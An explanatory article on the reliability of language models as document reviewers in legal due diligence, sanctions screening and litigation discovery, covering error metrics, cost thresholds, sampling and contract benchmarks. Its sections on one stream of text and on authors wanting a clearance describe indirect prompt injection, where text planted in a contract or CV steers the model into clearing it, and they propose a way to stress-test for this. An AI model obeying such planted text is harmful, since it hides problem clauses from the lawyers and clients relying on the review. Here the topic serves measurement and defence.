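# Language models as document reviewers: how reliable they are and how text in a document can mislead them

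## What language-model document review does and how its errors are counted

Document review means searching a large set of files for the ones that matter for a particular purpose, such as a contract that could spoil a company purchase, the record of a bank customer who may be on a sanctions list, or an email that the other side in a lawsuit has asked for. Junior lawyers and bank analysts have traditionally done most of it by reading. Over the past fifteen years or so, litigation teams have also used technology-assisted review, in which software learns from human decisions on some documents and then ranks or classifies the rest. Large language models don't need to be trained on human decisions from the case at hand. A lawyer or compliance officer describes in ordinary language what to look for, and the model applies that description to each document.

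A reviewer, human or machine, flags a document or an alert if it needs a person's attention and clears it if it needs no further attention. A miss is a document that the reviewer cleared but should have flagged.

### Three jobs

Before one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers carry out due diligence, reading the target's contracts, permits and corporate records for anything that would change the price or stop the deal. The seller puts the files in a virtual data room, an online repository with controlled access. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS is developing with the law firm GÖRG. LEXI sorts each file into one of 72 document types, answers a list of questions about it, and drafts a report from the answers once lawyers have checked them. One line in a sample report notes a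 change in the target's ownership and a required consent, with a risk rating of "high". If the lawyers overlook an issue like this, it can lead to a claim after the sale for fraud or for breach of the seller's assurances, as two practitioners warn in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026).

Banks search the names of all their customers against sanctions lists, and any name close enough to a listed one raises an alert. This produces a large volume of alerts, nearly all of them about innocent people with similar names. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) describes how a "level-1" analyst reviews each alert. The analyst checks whether the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry, and whether the name is really different or only another spelling, as Abdurrahman is of Abd al-Rahman.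 Under the study's written policy, the analyst may clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is not the listed person, and a different nationality is not enough. The analyst escalates all other alerts to a more senior investigator.

Alerts about possible money laundering go through a similar queue, but with more material attached. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) models such an alert as the rule or score that triggered it plus the surrounding transactions, including their amounts, dates, channels, counterparties and places. The analyst clears the alert only by finding the activity benign; the other options are to keep the customer under monitoring or open a case.

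The third job comes from litigation. Each party to a lawsuit must hand over the documents that the other side has requested and is entitled to, which is called discovery or disclosure, and lawyers call a document that falls under a request "responsive". Sexton's *Anatomy of a Gen AI Review* describes a contract dispute in which the client had collected 821,523 documents and faced 46 requests. His team sorted the requests into ten written prompts and ran a language model over the documents that remained after a first narrowing. The run ended with 32,172 documents marked responsive. Sexton works for the firm that ran the review, wrote for the software vendor's blog and altered some facts for confidentiality, so the account is best read as an illustration of the workflow. The flagged documents in this job are candidates for handing over to the opposing party, and the client keeps the rest.

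### From file to decision

Much of the sorting happens before any model runs. In Sexton's case, keyword searches and other restrictions removed roughly 620,000 documents, and the model reviewed 197,010. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, point out that teams who cull by keyword presume that the documents their search misses, the "null set", are irrelevant. Similarly, in sanctions screening, if the name search fails to match an unusual spelling, no alert arises and neither the analyst nor the model reviews the customer.

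Next, software converts each file to text, using optical character recognition to turn pictures of scanned pages into letters. LEXI also records where each paragraph and table stood on the page, so that a lawyer can later jump from an answer to its source. Other tools keep less information. According to Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria*, the guidance for aiR, a review tool widely sold to litigation teams, the model receives only a document's extracted text, without embedded images, advanced formatting or video. The company also advises against using aiR on spreadsheets with heavy formulas. A table of liabilities pasted into a contract as a picture would therefore be lost at this step, and the remaining text would look complete. Some files yield no text because they are damaged or locked, and LEXI labels these NO_ACCESS.

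The text then has to fit into the model. One way is to load it whole. Relativity's *Creating an aiR Review project* gives that tool's limits as 0.05 to 300 kilobytes of text per document, and warns that many files above 150 kilobytes will produce an error and no result. At about six characters a word, 300 kilobytes is some 50,000 words, which is enough for most contracts but perhaps not for a long agreement with all its annexes. The lower limit, about fifty characters, excludes very short messages. Sexton's team set aside 4,932 files for size and similar reasons and queued them for people to read. A search-based assistant from Relativity indexes only documents that have extracted text, and excludes any with more than five megabytes of it.

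The other way is to split the document, as LEXI does. It cuts long documents into overlapping chunks of several pages, sends each chunk to the model separately, and then uses another model call to reconcile the partial answers. The overlap helps keep a sentence whole when it runs across a page break. It helps less with a clause on page 80 that depends on a definition on page 3, because the two passages may never appear in the same call, and the reconciling step has only what the earlier calls returned.

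The system then joins the text to a written question or policy. In LEXI the questions are short descriptions of what to find, such as the governing law, and the document's type determines which questions apply. If the system wrongly files a lease as an insurance policy and no lawyer corrects it, the lease will get insurance questions, so a clause can reach the model intact and still go unexamined. In Huyut's set-up the model gets a policy of 291 words, the customer's record and the full list entry. For litigation, Relativity's users write a summary of the case, the people and terms involved, and the criteria for relevance, all within 15,000 characters. Relativity tells them to summarise the opposing party's request instead of pasting it in, because the originals are often too long and complex to work well. The summary can omit part of the request, which leaves the question incomplete.

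The model usually answers in a fixed format. LEXI prompts the model for an answer, an explanation and word-for-word source passages with page numbers, and instructs it to return "not_found" instead of guessing when the information is absent. Software then checks whether each quoted passage occurs in the document. A "not_found" answer has no passage to quote, so a lawyer who doubts it has to go back to the document. Relativity's tool returns a prediction and a score, and adds a written rationale, a counterargument and citations for each document it predicts to be relevant.

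The last step is routing. LEXI passes every extracted answer to a lawyer before it can enter the report. Sexton's client treated every document that scored 2 or higher on the tool's 0-to-4 scale as responsive, including borderline ones. Failed answers also need a rule. Huyut cautiously counts any reply the software cannot parse as an escalation. If a system put unreadable replies and failed files in the cleared pile instead, technical faults would become misses that the totals would not show.

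### One stream of text

Combining the question and the document creates a weakness. A language model receives the lawyer's question and the contract as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. It has no built-in boundary between instructions and the material under review. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can pass a command and a user's data separately so that the engine never executes the data. Developers can mark the document as data, or train a model to give instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles one. David C thinks such measures reduce the risk but doubts that a complete fix will ever exist. Indirect prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the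 material under review as an instruction. It is "indirect" because whoever writes the text has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the software to approve it for interview.

In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work at the contract-review company Ivo AI, note that in contract review the input itself is untrusted, because a counterparty wrote the contract and may gain from a wrong answer to a question like "Does this contract contain a service-level agreement?" Contracts are also full of legitimate commands, such as "the supplier shall", which makes a planted command harder to pick out. Planted text can also simply assert that a point is already settled. Old emails in a lawsuit are probably less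 likely to contain planted text, as most of the people who wrote them didn't expect them to be reviewed.

### Counting the errors

The vocabulary for errors comes largely from litigation, where vendors and lawyers once used the same words for different things. *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013) set common terms, which judges have since used in their opinions. One invented example is enough to define them.

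Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 documents, 200 of which contain a problem. It flags 90% of those 200 and 5% of the other 9,800.

| | Has a problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all documents that should be flagged, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Litigators call it richness. Recall is the share of those documents that the reviewer flagged, which is 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that should have been flagged, which is 180 of 670, or 27%. Someone checking the flagged documents will therefore find nearly three false flags for every correct one.

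The elusion rate is the share of cleared documents that are misses, here 20 of 9,330, or 0.21%. Relativity's *Review validation statistics* calls it the "error rate of the discard pile". An elusion rate of 0.21% sounds far better than a recall of 90%, but both figures describe the same 20 missed documents. The elusion rate looks better because it divides those misses by all the documents the reviewer cleared, whereas recall is based on the 200 it had to find.

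Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the most familiar measure but the least useful here. The reviewer in the example gets 180 flags and 9,310 clearances right, for an accuracy of 94.9%. A reviewer that cleared all 10,000 documents unread would be right about the 9,800 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 98%, but its recall would be zero. The software company Nuix notes in its *Glossary* that accuracy can be high even when a system has found few of the documents that matter.

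Real base rates vary considerably. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives a base rate of about 7.3% for a set of 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation, and 0.3% to 1.5% for the search topics in a 2009 benchmark built on company emails. Precision and elusion both change with the base rate, even when a reviewer catches the same share of problem documents and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones, so neither figure carries over from one collection to another.

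Recall figures can mislead in a different way, because a recall of 90% may cover only the documents that reached the model. Suppose 20 of the 200 problem documents are scans without usable text, and the system drops them. If the model finds 90% of the remaining 180, it finds 162, which is 81% of the original 200. The shortfall grows quickly when several stages each miss documents. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search, a classifier and a human reader applied in turn, each finding 70% of the relevant documents that reach it. Together they find 70% × 70% × 70%, or 34%. Interpreting a recall figure therefore requires knowing at which stage the count of relevant documents began.

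In practice, nobody knows which 200 documents have the problem, so teams estimate these figures from random samples, including samples of the cleared pile. They score the model against a reference judgment, which is the decision a human reviewer made on the same document. Sexton's team had a pair of attorneys read 1,000 randomly chosen documents for this purpose before the full run. Relativity's validation software assumes the human decisions are correct and does not check them. Cormack and Grossman object to reading too much into the result, because recall and precision measured this way depend on whose judgment served as the standard. When the model and an attorney disagree about a document, the disagreement is counted as a model error, even when the attorney misread the document.

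## Why clearing a document needs more evidence than flagging it

A lawyer reads the contracts a model flags, but usually nobody reads the ones it clears, so a wrong clearance tends to stand. This is the main reason to ask for more evidence before clearing a document than before flagging one. There are other reasons, and none of them holds in every kind of review.

### What a person can check

A flag normally gives the checker a place to look. Suppose a model flags a supply agreement because clause 14 lets the customer terminate if the supplier changes owners. A lawyer can read clause 14 and decide within a minute or two whether the flag was right. Clearing the same agreement implies that no clause does this, and a lawyer can confirm that only by reading the whole agreement.

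A clearance also depends on every earlier step having worked. If the software failed to extract a scanned annex, the flag on clause 14 is still correct, but a clearance of the same file may be wrong because the model never read the annex.

The case for requiring more evidence to clear a document than to flag it is weaker for some questions. If a bank analyst clears a sanctions alert because the dates of birth conflict, a colleague can check that in seconds. For other questions, the flag needs more evidence. If lawyers want to know which leases lack a cap on liability, flagging a lease means claiming that it contains no cap, while a reviewer who clears it can quote the cap. It is always harder to check that something is absent than that it is present, and in most review work, clearing a document means claiming that something is absent.

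### Where the errors come to light

The lawyer who reads a flagged document finds out at once if the flag was false. Problem documents that the model missed stay in the cleared pile, and reading more flagged documents doesn't help anyone estimate how many there are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two collections that match in every flagged document, including which of them deserved the flag. In one collection every cleared document is harmless, and in the other every cleared document has a problem. Someone who reads only flagged documents can't tell which collection they have, so the only upper limit they can guarantee on the number of misses is the size of the cleared pile, however many flags they check.

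The same gap affects published error rates. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared how two human workflows and seven language-model runs screened 1,131 abstracts to decide which articles deserved a full reading for a research review about the meaning of gaze. The researchers then assessed 859 articles in full and found 316 that belonged in the review. The human workflows and the best model runs each caught 82% to 84% of those 316. But 209 abstracts never went forward to a full reading, so nobody knows how many of those articles also belonged, and the researchers therefore call their recall figures "operational". If 20 of the 209 did belong, a workflow that scored 82% and had rejected all 20 would have found about 77% of the relevant articles.

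The study also shows how much a clearance can depend on chance. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 twice under nominally identical conditions. The two runs had almost the same recall but produced different decisions on 94 abstracts, and 29 of the 316 eligible articles passed in only one run. A team that ran the model once would have had no sign that those decisions were unstable.

Some misses surface later. The buyer of a company may learn about an overlooked clause when a customer invokes it, after the deal has closed. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, cite two literature reviews in which ChatGPT-4 wrongly rejected 16 and 35 papers at the first stage. After people had read the full texts, only 2 and 4 of these still counted as lost. They credit this to the review process, whose later stages can recover some misses, rather than to the model. A firm that files its cleared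 documents away has no such later stage.

This difference in feedback probably also affects how teams adjust their systems. Reviewers complain about false flags because they have to read them, but nobody complains about misses they don't know about, so a team that rewrites its prompt in response to complaints will tend to push the model towards clearing more documents.

### What each error costs

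Let *p* be the probability that a document has a problem, C_flag the cost of a false flag and C_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the document has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_flag, and clearing it has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_flag,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_flag / (C_flag + C_miss).

If missing a harmful document is as bad as flagging a harmless one, a reviewer should flag any document that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 10 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, it falls to 1/101, or about 1%, so the reviewer should flag even a document that is 98% likely to be harmless.

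To use the rule, a team needs probabilities, and a score of 2 on a vendor's 0-to-4 scale isn't one until someone has measured how often documents with that score turn out to have a problem. The team also needs to decide how many times worse a missed problem is than a false flag, and published work gives little guidance on this. Madeyski and colleagues looked at 29 papers on screening literature with language models. Five claimed savings in workload, but none of those five assigned any penalty to the relevant articles that the model missed. One other paper counted a miss as 30 times worse than a false flag. Madeyski and colleagues use 10 to 1 and admit that they have "no independent rationale" for it.

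A rough ratio is often enough. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark that included a set of 9,695 software-engineering articles, 515 of them relevant. Newer models have replaced the ones in the benchmark, but the counts still show how the choice of ratio works. The table applies the cost formula above to those counts, with one false flag as the unit.

| Model | False flags | Misses | Relevant articles lost | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 10:1 | Cost at 100:1 |
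|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 213 | 326 | 63.3% | 539 | 3,473 | 32,813 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 331 | 226 | 43.9% | 557 | 2,591 | 22,931 |
| GPT-4o | 1,743 | 30 | 5.8% | 1,773 | 2,043 | 4,743 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7,598 | 10 | 1.9% | 7,608 | 7,698 | 8,598 |
| Ministral 8B (flagged everything) | 9,180 | 0 | 0% | 9,180 | 9,180 | 9,180 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 94.4%, but missed almost two thirds of the relevant articles. GPT-4o becomes the best choice once a miss counts for more than about seven false flags, so a team unsure whether to weight misses at 10 to 1 or 100 to 1 would pick it either way. Madeyski and colleagues also choose GPT-4o, using their own correlation coefficient, which gives each relevant article ten times the weight of an irrelevant one.

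### When the author wants a clearance

The errors described so far are accidental, but a counterparty can also cause them deliberately by planting text in a contract. A counterparty who hopes a bad clause will go unread gains if the model clears the contract. If the model flags it, a lawyer reads the clause, as would have happened without the model. Anyone who plants text to hide a clause will therefore try to make the model miss it, and will do so in the documents where a miss does the most damage.

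The usual figures would show little of this in the invented collection of 10,000 documents. As before, 200 documents have a problem, and the model normally flags 90% of them. Suppose 100 of the 200 contain planted text and the model clears all 100. It still flags 90 of the other 100.

| | No planted text | Planted text in 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Problem documents flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Misses | 20 | 110 |
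| All documents flagged | 670 | 580 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| Precision | 27% | 16% |
| Elusion rate | 0.21% | 1.17% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 94.0% |

Recall has halved, but accuracy has dropped by less than one percentage point. The elusion rate is still only about 1.2%, so a manager could truthfully report that nearly 99% of the cleared documents are harmless. There are 90 fewer flags, which could easily pass for ordinary variation between batches.

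The cost rule does reflect the change, provided that someone knows the elusion rate. Suppose again that one miss counts as much as 100 false flags. Without planted text, reading the whole cleared pile would mean reading 9,310 harmless documents to avoid 20 misses, which count as much as 2,000 false flags, so leaving the pile unread is the better choice. With planted text, reading the same number of harmless documents would avoid 110 misses, which count as much as 11,000 false flags. The elusion rate is now above the 1% threshold, and having people read everything the model cleared is the better choice.

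A recall figure from an earlier test doesn't show how often planted text will make the model miss a problem document if the test documents contained no such text. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test that could be adapted to measure this. The tester takes documents known to be relevant, alters them by a method fixed in advance, such as paraphrasing or simulated scanning errors, and counts how many the system fails to select. If a tester added planted text to 300 randomly chosen problem documents and the model still flagged all of them, the true failure rate for that kind of text would be below about 1.2%, with 97.5% confidence. But the result would cover only the alterations the tester declared, and an author with something to hide could try another wording.

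A more general check is to have a person read a random sample of the cleared documents. Nobody has to guess the wording of the misleading text, and text that sways a model may not affect a lawyer. In the example, a random sample of 300 documents from the manipulated pile would contain at least one miss about 97% of the time.

### What a clean sample shows

It's tempting to read a sample with no misses in it as proof that the cleared pile is safe. How much it proves depends on the size of the sample. If the true elusion rate is *e*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cleared documents include no miss is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the one for which

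(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *e* is about 3/*n*. After a clean sample of *n* documents, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the elusion rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who wrote about it in a medical journal in 1983. Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people, but warns that finding no cases doesn't show that the treatment is harmless.

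Suppose a lawyer reads 300 of the 9,330 documents cleared in the original example and finds no misses. The upper limit on the elusion rate is then 3/300, or 1%, which is about 93 of the cleared documents. The model flagged 180 problem documents, so its recall could be as low as 180 out of 273, or 66%. The example actually has 20 misses, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time.

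Showing that the pile holds at most 20 misses takes far more reading. Twenty in 9,330 is 0.21%, and dividing 3 by 0.21% gives a required sample of about 1,400 with no misses. If the pile does hold 20 misses, a sample of that size will contain three on average and will contain none only about one time in 25. A model with 90% recall would therefore nearly always fail this test. A team can allow for a few misses in the sample, but each one weakens the result considerably. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, finding no misses in a sample of 300 from 70,000 excluded sentences leaves room for 853 misses. One miss in the sample raises that limit to 1,287, and two raise it to 1,668.

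The same clean sample can also support very different claims about recall. In that worked example, the selected sentences include at least 4,983 relevant ones, so recall is at least 85% even though 853 others could have been missed. In the due diligence example, the flagged pile contains only 180 problem documents, so 93 possible misses could lower recall to 66%. Clearances are hardest to support when the problem is rare, as it usually is in due diligence and sanctions screening.

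Choosing documents more cleverly can save some of this reading, but there is a minimum. An exact calculation that accounts for the finite size of the pile lowers the 1,400 to about 1,240. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid method has to inspect a number of cleared documents roughly proportional to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses it is meant to rule out. This holds even if the method uses the documents already inspected to pick the next one, and even if someone also reads every flagged document. This is because a few misses could be anywhere in the pile, and a person who opens only a few documents will probably not find one. For 9,330 documents and 21 misses, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, their formula shows that a method must inspect at least 400 documents on average.

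Litigation teams have often chosen sample sizes differently, by margin of error. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate an elusion rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Two percent of the 9,330 cleared documents is 187, nearly as many as all the problem documents in the collection. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that people wrongly apply such margins to recall, which is estimated only from the relevant documents in the sample. A random sample of 385 from the whole collection of 10,000, which teams describe as having a 5% margin of error, would include about eight problem documents, and a sample of 2,400 would include about 48. Grossman and Cormack conclude that samples like these may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

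The calculations also assume that the team draws one sample and accepts the result. A team whose check fails, as happened in a litigation review discussed later, will normally improve the review and sample again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, discuss a common rule called "accept on zero", under which the team keeps reviewing and drawing new samples until one comes back clean. With enough attempts, a bad pile will produce a clean sample by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that documents used to improve a prompt can't then serve as evidence that the improved prompt works. The team needs a fresh sample, or a plan for repeated testing made before it looks at any results.

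The person who reads the sample can also miss problems. If that person recognises at least 80% of the problems in it, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's correction divides the upper limit by 0.8. The 1% limit from the clean sample of 300 becomes 1.25%, and the lowest possible recall drops from 66% to about 61%. The correction requires a known minimum for the reader's recognition rate. Grossman and Cormack warn that if readers know or can guess how a document was previously coded, there is no limit on how wrong the estimate can be.

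### The case against flagging too much

A system that flags every document misses nothing, but it is useless because it saves no reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore set a limit on misses and look for the system that meets it with the least reading. In the benchmark results above, GPT-4.1 nano found 20 more relevant articles than GPT-4o but also raised 5,855 more false flags, or 293 for each extra article. GPT-4.1 nano is never the best choice in that table, however heavily misses are weighted against false flags. If misses matter enough to prefer it to GPT-4o, reading everything is better still.

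Extra flags can also lead to more misses. The threshold formula holds only if the person who reads a flagged document always recognises the problem. If they recognise it only a fraction *h* of the time, flagging is less useful and the threshold becomes C_flag / (C_flag + *h* × C_miss). If C_miss is 100 times C_flag and the reader recognises half the problems, the threshold roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. A longer queue may also lower *h*. In an invented example, a lawyer reads 670 flagged documents, 180 of which have real problems, and recognises 95% of those, or 171. The team then makes the model more cautious, and it flags 2,000 documents, 190 of which have real problems. The lawyer, now tired, recognises only 85% of those, or about 162. How far attention drops will vary, but the model's recall can rise while reviewers find fewer problems.

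A false flag can harm people other than the reviewer. A bank may lose a few minutes of an analyst's time, while the customer's payment may not arrive or their account may become unusable. A bank that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for flagging too low. If a miss has a weight of 100, and including the harm to the customer raises the weight of a false flag from 1 to 10, the threshold rises from about 1% to 9%. In a company sale, each doubtful clause can lead to another round of questions to the seller, and enough of them can delay the signing. Much of this harm is avoidable if a flag leads only to a prompt check by a person. It becomes serious when the flag itself blocks the payment or when a long queue delays the check by weeks.

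Some authors may also want to trigger flags. A business could word a complaint so that a competitor's transactions set off alerts. A seller could fill a data room with alarming but harmless letters, so that the buyer's lawyers have less time for the contract that matters. In the second case, the false flags are meant to make the lawyers miss a real problem, and a lower threshold for flagging would make the tactic more effective.

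The asymmetry reverses when a false flag does more harm than a miss, because the threshold then rises above 50%. This can happen in litigation if a party hands over every document that the model marks as responsive without anyone reading it first. A false flag may then give the opponent a confidential letter from the party's lawyers. The opponent has no reason to complain, and even if a court orders the letter returned, they will still know what it said. If the model wrongly holds back a relevant email, the party can still hand it over a month later. If a mistaken disclosure is ten times as harmful as a late email, the party should hand over a document unread only when the model gives it a probability above 91% of being responsive.

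## Tests on contracts with known answers

In live review, nobody knows how many problem documents a model has missed. In a test with known answers, people have already identified what the model should find. Lawyers may have read a set of contracts and marked every clause of certain kinds, or the testers may have inserted errors into real agreements and recorded where they put them. The model then reviews the contracts, and the testers count how many of the marked clauses or inserted errors it finds.

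### Finding marked clauses

Several of these tests use the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), which contains 510 commercial contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *CUAD* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that the contracts cover 25 types of agreement and range from a few pages to well over a hundred. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training marked 13,101 clauses, supervised by experienced lawyers. The labels fall into 41 categories, from basic facts such as the governing law to terms that could disrupt a deal, such as a customer's right to terminate if the supplier changes owners.

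Researchers usually test models on 102 of the contracts. They ask one question per contract about each of 41 kinds of clause, which makes 4,182 questions. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counts 1,244 questions that have an answer in the contract and 2,938 that have none. The average contract therefore contains about 12 of the 41 kinds of clause.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) put these questions to 19 models. Each model received the full text of a contract and was asked to copy out the sentences that answered the question, or to reply "no related clause" if there were none. When a clause did exist, Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave that reply 1.1% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.1% for GPT-4.1. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model that a law firm could run on its own computers, did so 30.6% of the time. These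 models date from around mid-2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

GPT-4.1's 7.1% amounts to about 88 clauses in 102 contracts, or nearly one per contract. Gemini's 1.1% amounts to about 14, but Gemini also returned text for many questions that had no answer. Liu and colleagues don't report how often each model did this. It is possible to work it out from two scores they do report, F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight, and F2, which gives recall more. If both scores pool all the questions, recall *R* follows from

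3/*R* = 5/F2 − 2/F1,

and *R* and F1 together give the precision and the number of false answers. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Model | Clause exists, model said there was none | Clause exists, model returned all the marked text | No clause exists, model returned text anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 62% | 32% |
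| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 69% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B (compressed) | 30.6% | 35% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 31% | 84% |

Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, never wrongly reported a clause as missing, but only because it nearly always quoted something. Someone choosing a model by the first column alone would therefore pick Gemma, which saves the least reading.

The figures in the second column are lower than one might expect because Liu and colleagues counted a clause as found only if the model returned the whole marked passage. GPT-4.1 failed this standard for 31% of the clauses. In only 7% of cases it said that the clause did not exist, and in the remaining failures it quoted part of the clause or a different passage. A lawyer who receives part of a clause will usually read the rest, so the share of clauses that a lawyer would have missed lies between 7% and 31%.

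A model can quote a clause in full and still misstate it in its answer. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), which covers all 510 contracts, therefore checks whether an extracted clause keeps the right numbers, dates and exceptions. Another language model does the checking, which introduces its own errors.

The averages also hide large differences between types of clause. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the highest F1 score in *ContractEval*, scored around 0.9 for governing law and the names of the parties. It scored close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal, all of which a buyer's lawyers would want to know about.

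Scores for rare clauses rest on few examples, though. Tekin found that only 9 of the 41 categories had at least 30 test contracts with the clause and 30 without it. Source code escrow, an arrangement in which a software supplier deposits its code with a third party, appears in just one test contract. The model Tekin studied, an older and much smaller one trained on CUAD, returned nothing for this category in any of the 102 contracts. It was therefore correct on all 101 contracts without the clause but missed all five relevant passages in the one that had it.

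Newer models have also answered CUAD questions, but in an easier form. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave each model a single clause and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Their report, *Thomson*, covers models trained by the legal publisher and software company Thomson Reuters. The models didn't have to find the clause in a long contract, so these results can't show whether miss rates have fallen since 2025.

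### Finding inserted errors

*ContractScrub* provides better evidence about 2026 models. It tests "scrubbing", the lawyers' last check for drafting errors before the parties sign. Such errors include a reference to clause 9.1 that should point to clause 10.1, or a capitalised term that the contract never defines. To build the test, nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice read 44 CUAD contracts afresh, recorded the errors already there and inserted more so that each kind was well represented. The model gets the whole contract and one of nine categories to look for, and it has to return every item in that category with its location. About half of the 3,014 items are defined terms that the model only has to list, and the rest are errors of eight kinds.

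The main score is recall, averaged so that each category counts equally. The designers chose recall because they consider a miss worse than a false flag. Only one model scored above 60% in the version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Chen and colleagues report scores of 65.4% for GPT-5.4, 61.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 59.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 51.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. Listing defined terms is probably the easiest of the nine tasks. If GPT-5.4 listed every term correctly, its average for the other eight, which are kinds of error, would be about 61%.

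The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they would be in practice, because it counts each occurrence of an error separately. If an undefined term appears six times, a model that reports it once gets one item out of six, though a lawyer who learned of one occurrence would search for the others. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest, since it built the test and entered its own model. That model scored 56.3%, below three competitors, so there is no obvious sign that the test favours it.

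Skill at finding inserted errors may not carry over to ordinary review. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes an open model for Japanese law. Its developers put one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, into 322 sound clauses from government model contracts and trained the model to find them. They then tested it on review checklists drawn from official commentary on a different set of contracts. The training didn't help much, because the checklists stressed other matters, such as how a term might affect a later sale of the company. The open models they tested all covered between 17% and 27% of the checklist points, while Anthropic's Opus covered 47.5%. The developers' own model did worst on clauses tilted against the client, which a client most needs to know about. The test has only 93 review items, so small differences between models mean little, but there is a wide gap between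 finding known errors and raising the points an expert would raise.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors on a much larger scale, using language models to produce more than 7,500 altered contracts from CUAD and from ContractNLI, a collection of non-disclosure agreements. The alterations make a contract conflict with itself or with the law, and include vague wording, removed text, misused terms, broken structure and contradictions. A Gemini model filtered out weak alterations, and three researchers in language processing checked a quarter of the rest and accepted 98.6% of that sample. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic but, unlike in *ContractScrub*, lawyers didn't check the individual errors.

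In the simplest task, the model read a contract, altered or original, and answered whether it contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for 90% to 96% of the altered CUAD contracts, depending on the kind of error, but its precision was about 49%. Since about half of the contracts were altered, it must also have answered yes for roughly 95% of the originals, so its answers would not help a lawyer tell the two apart. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most accurate model on these contracts, but its accuracy never exceeded 55%, and guessing would give about 50%.

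Some of the results are so poor that they cast doubt on the test. Llama 3.3 was right only 9% of the time on one kind of error. A model that lacked legal skill would score near 50%, so a score of 9% suggests that something other than the inserted errors separated the two sets of contracts. Real contracts also contain flaws, so a model that answers yes about an original contract may be correct even though the scoring treats it as wrong. The test shows that a general question like "Are there any discrepancies?" got useless answers from these four models, all of them now old, but it is weaker evidence about which errors they can detect.

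### Noticing what is missing

Roy Choudhury and colleagues open with the American case *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee under the contract. No sentence in the contract would have looked wrong, so a reviewer could have noticed the problem only by knowing that such contracts usually have a waiver and checking for one.

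Each CUAD question names what to look for, such as a cap on liability, so when the contract has no such clause, the model only has to recognise that no passage fits. The models in *ContractEval* were still worse at this than at spotting a clause that was there. GPT-4.1 missed 7% of the clauses that existed but returned text for 20% of the questions with no answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 1% and 48%. The Qwen model was the exception because it replied "no related clause" so readily.

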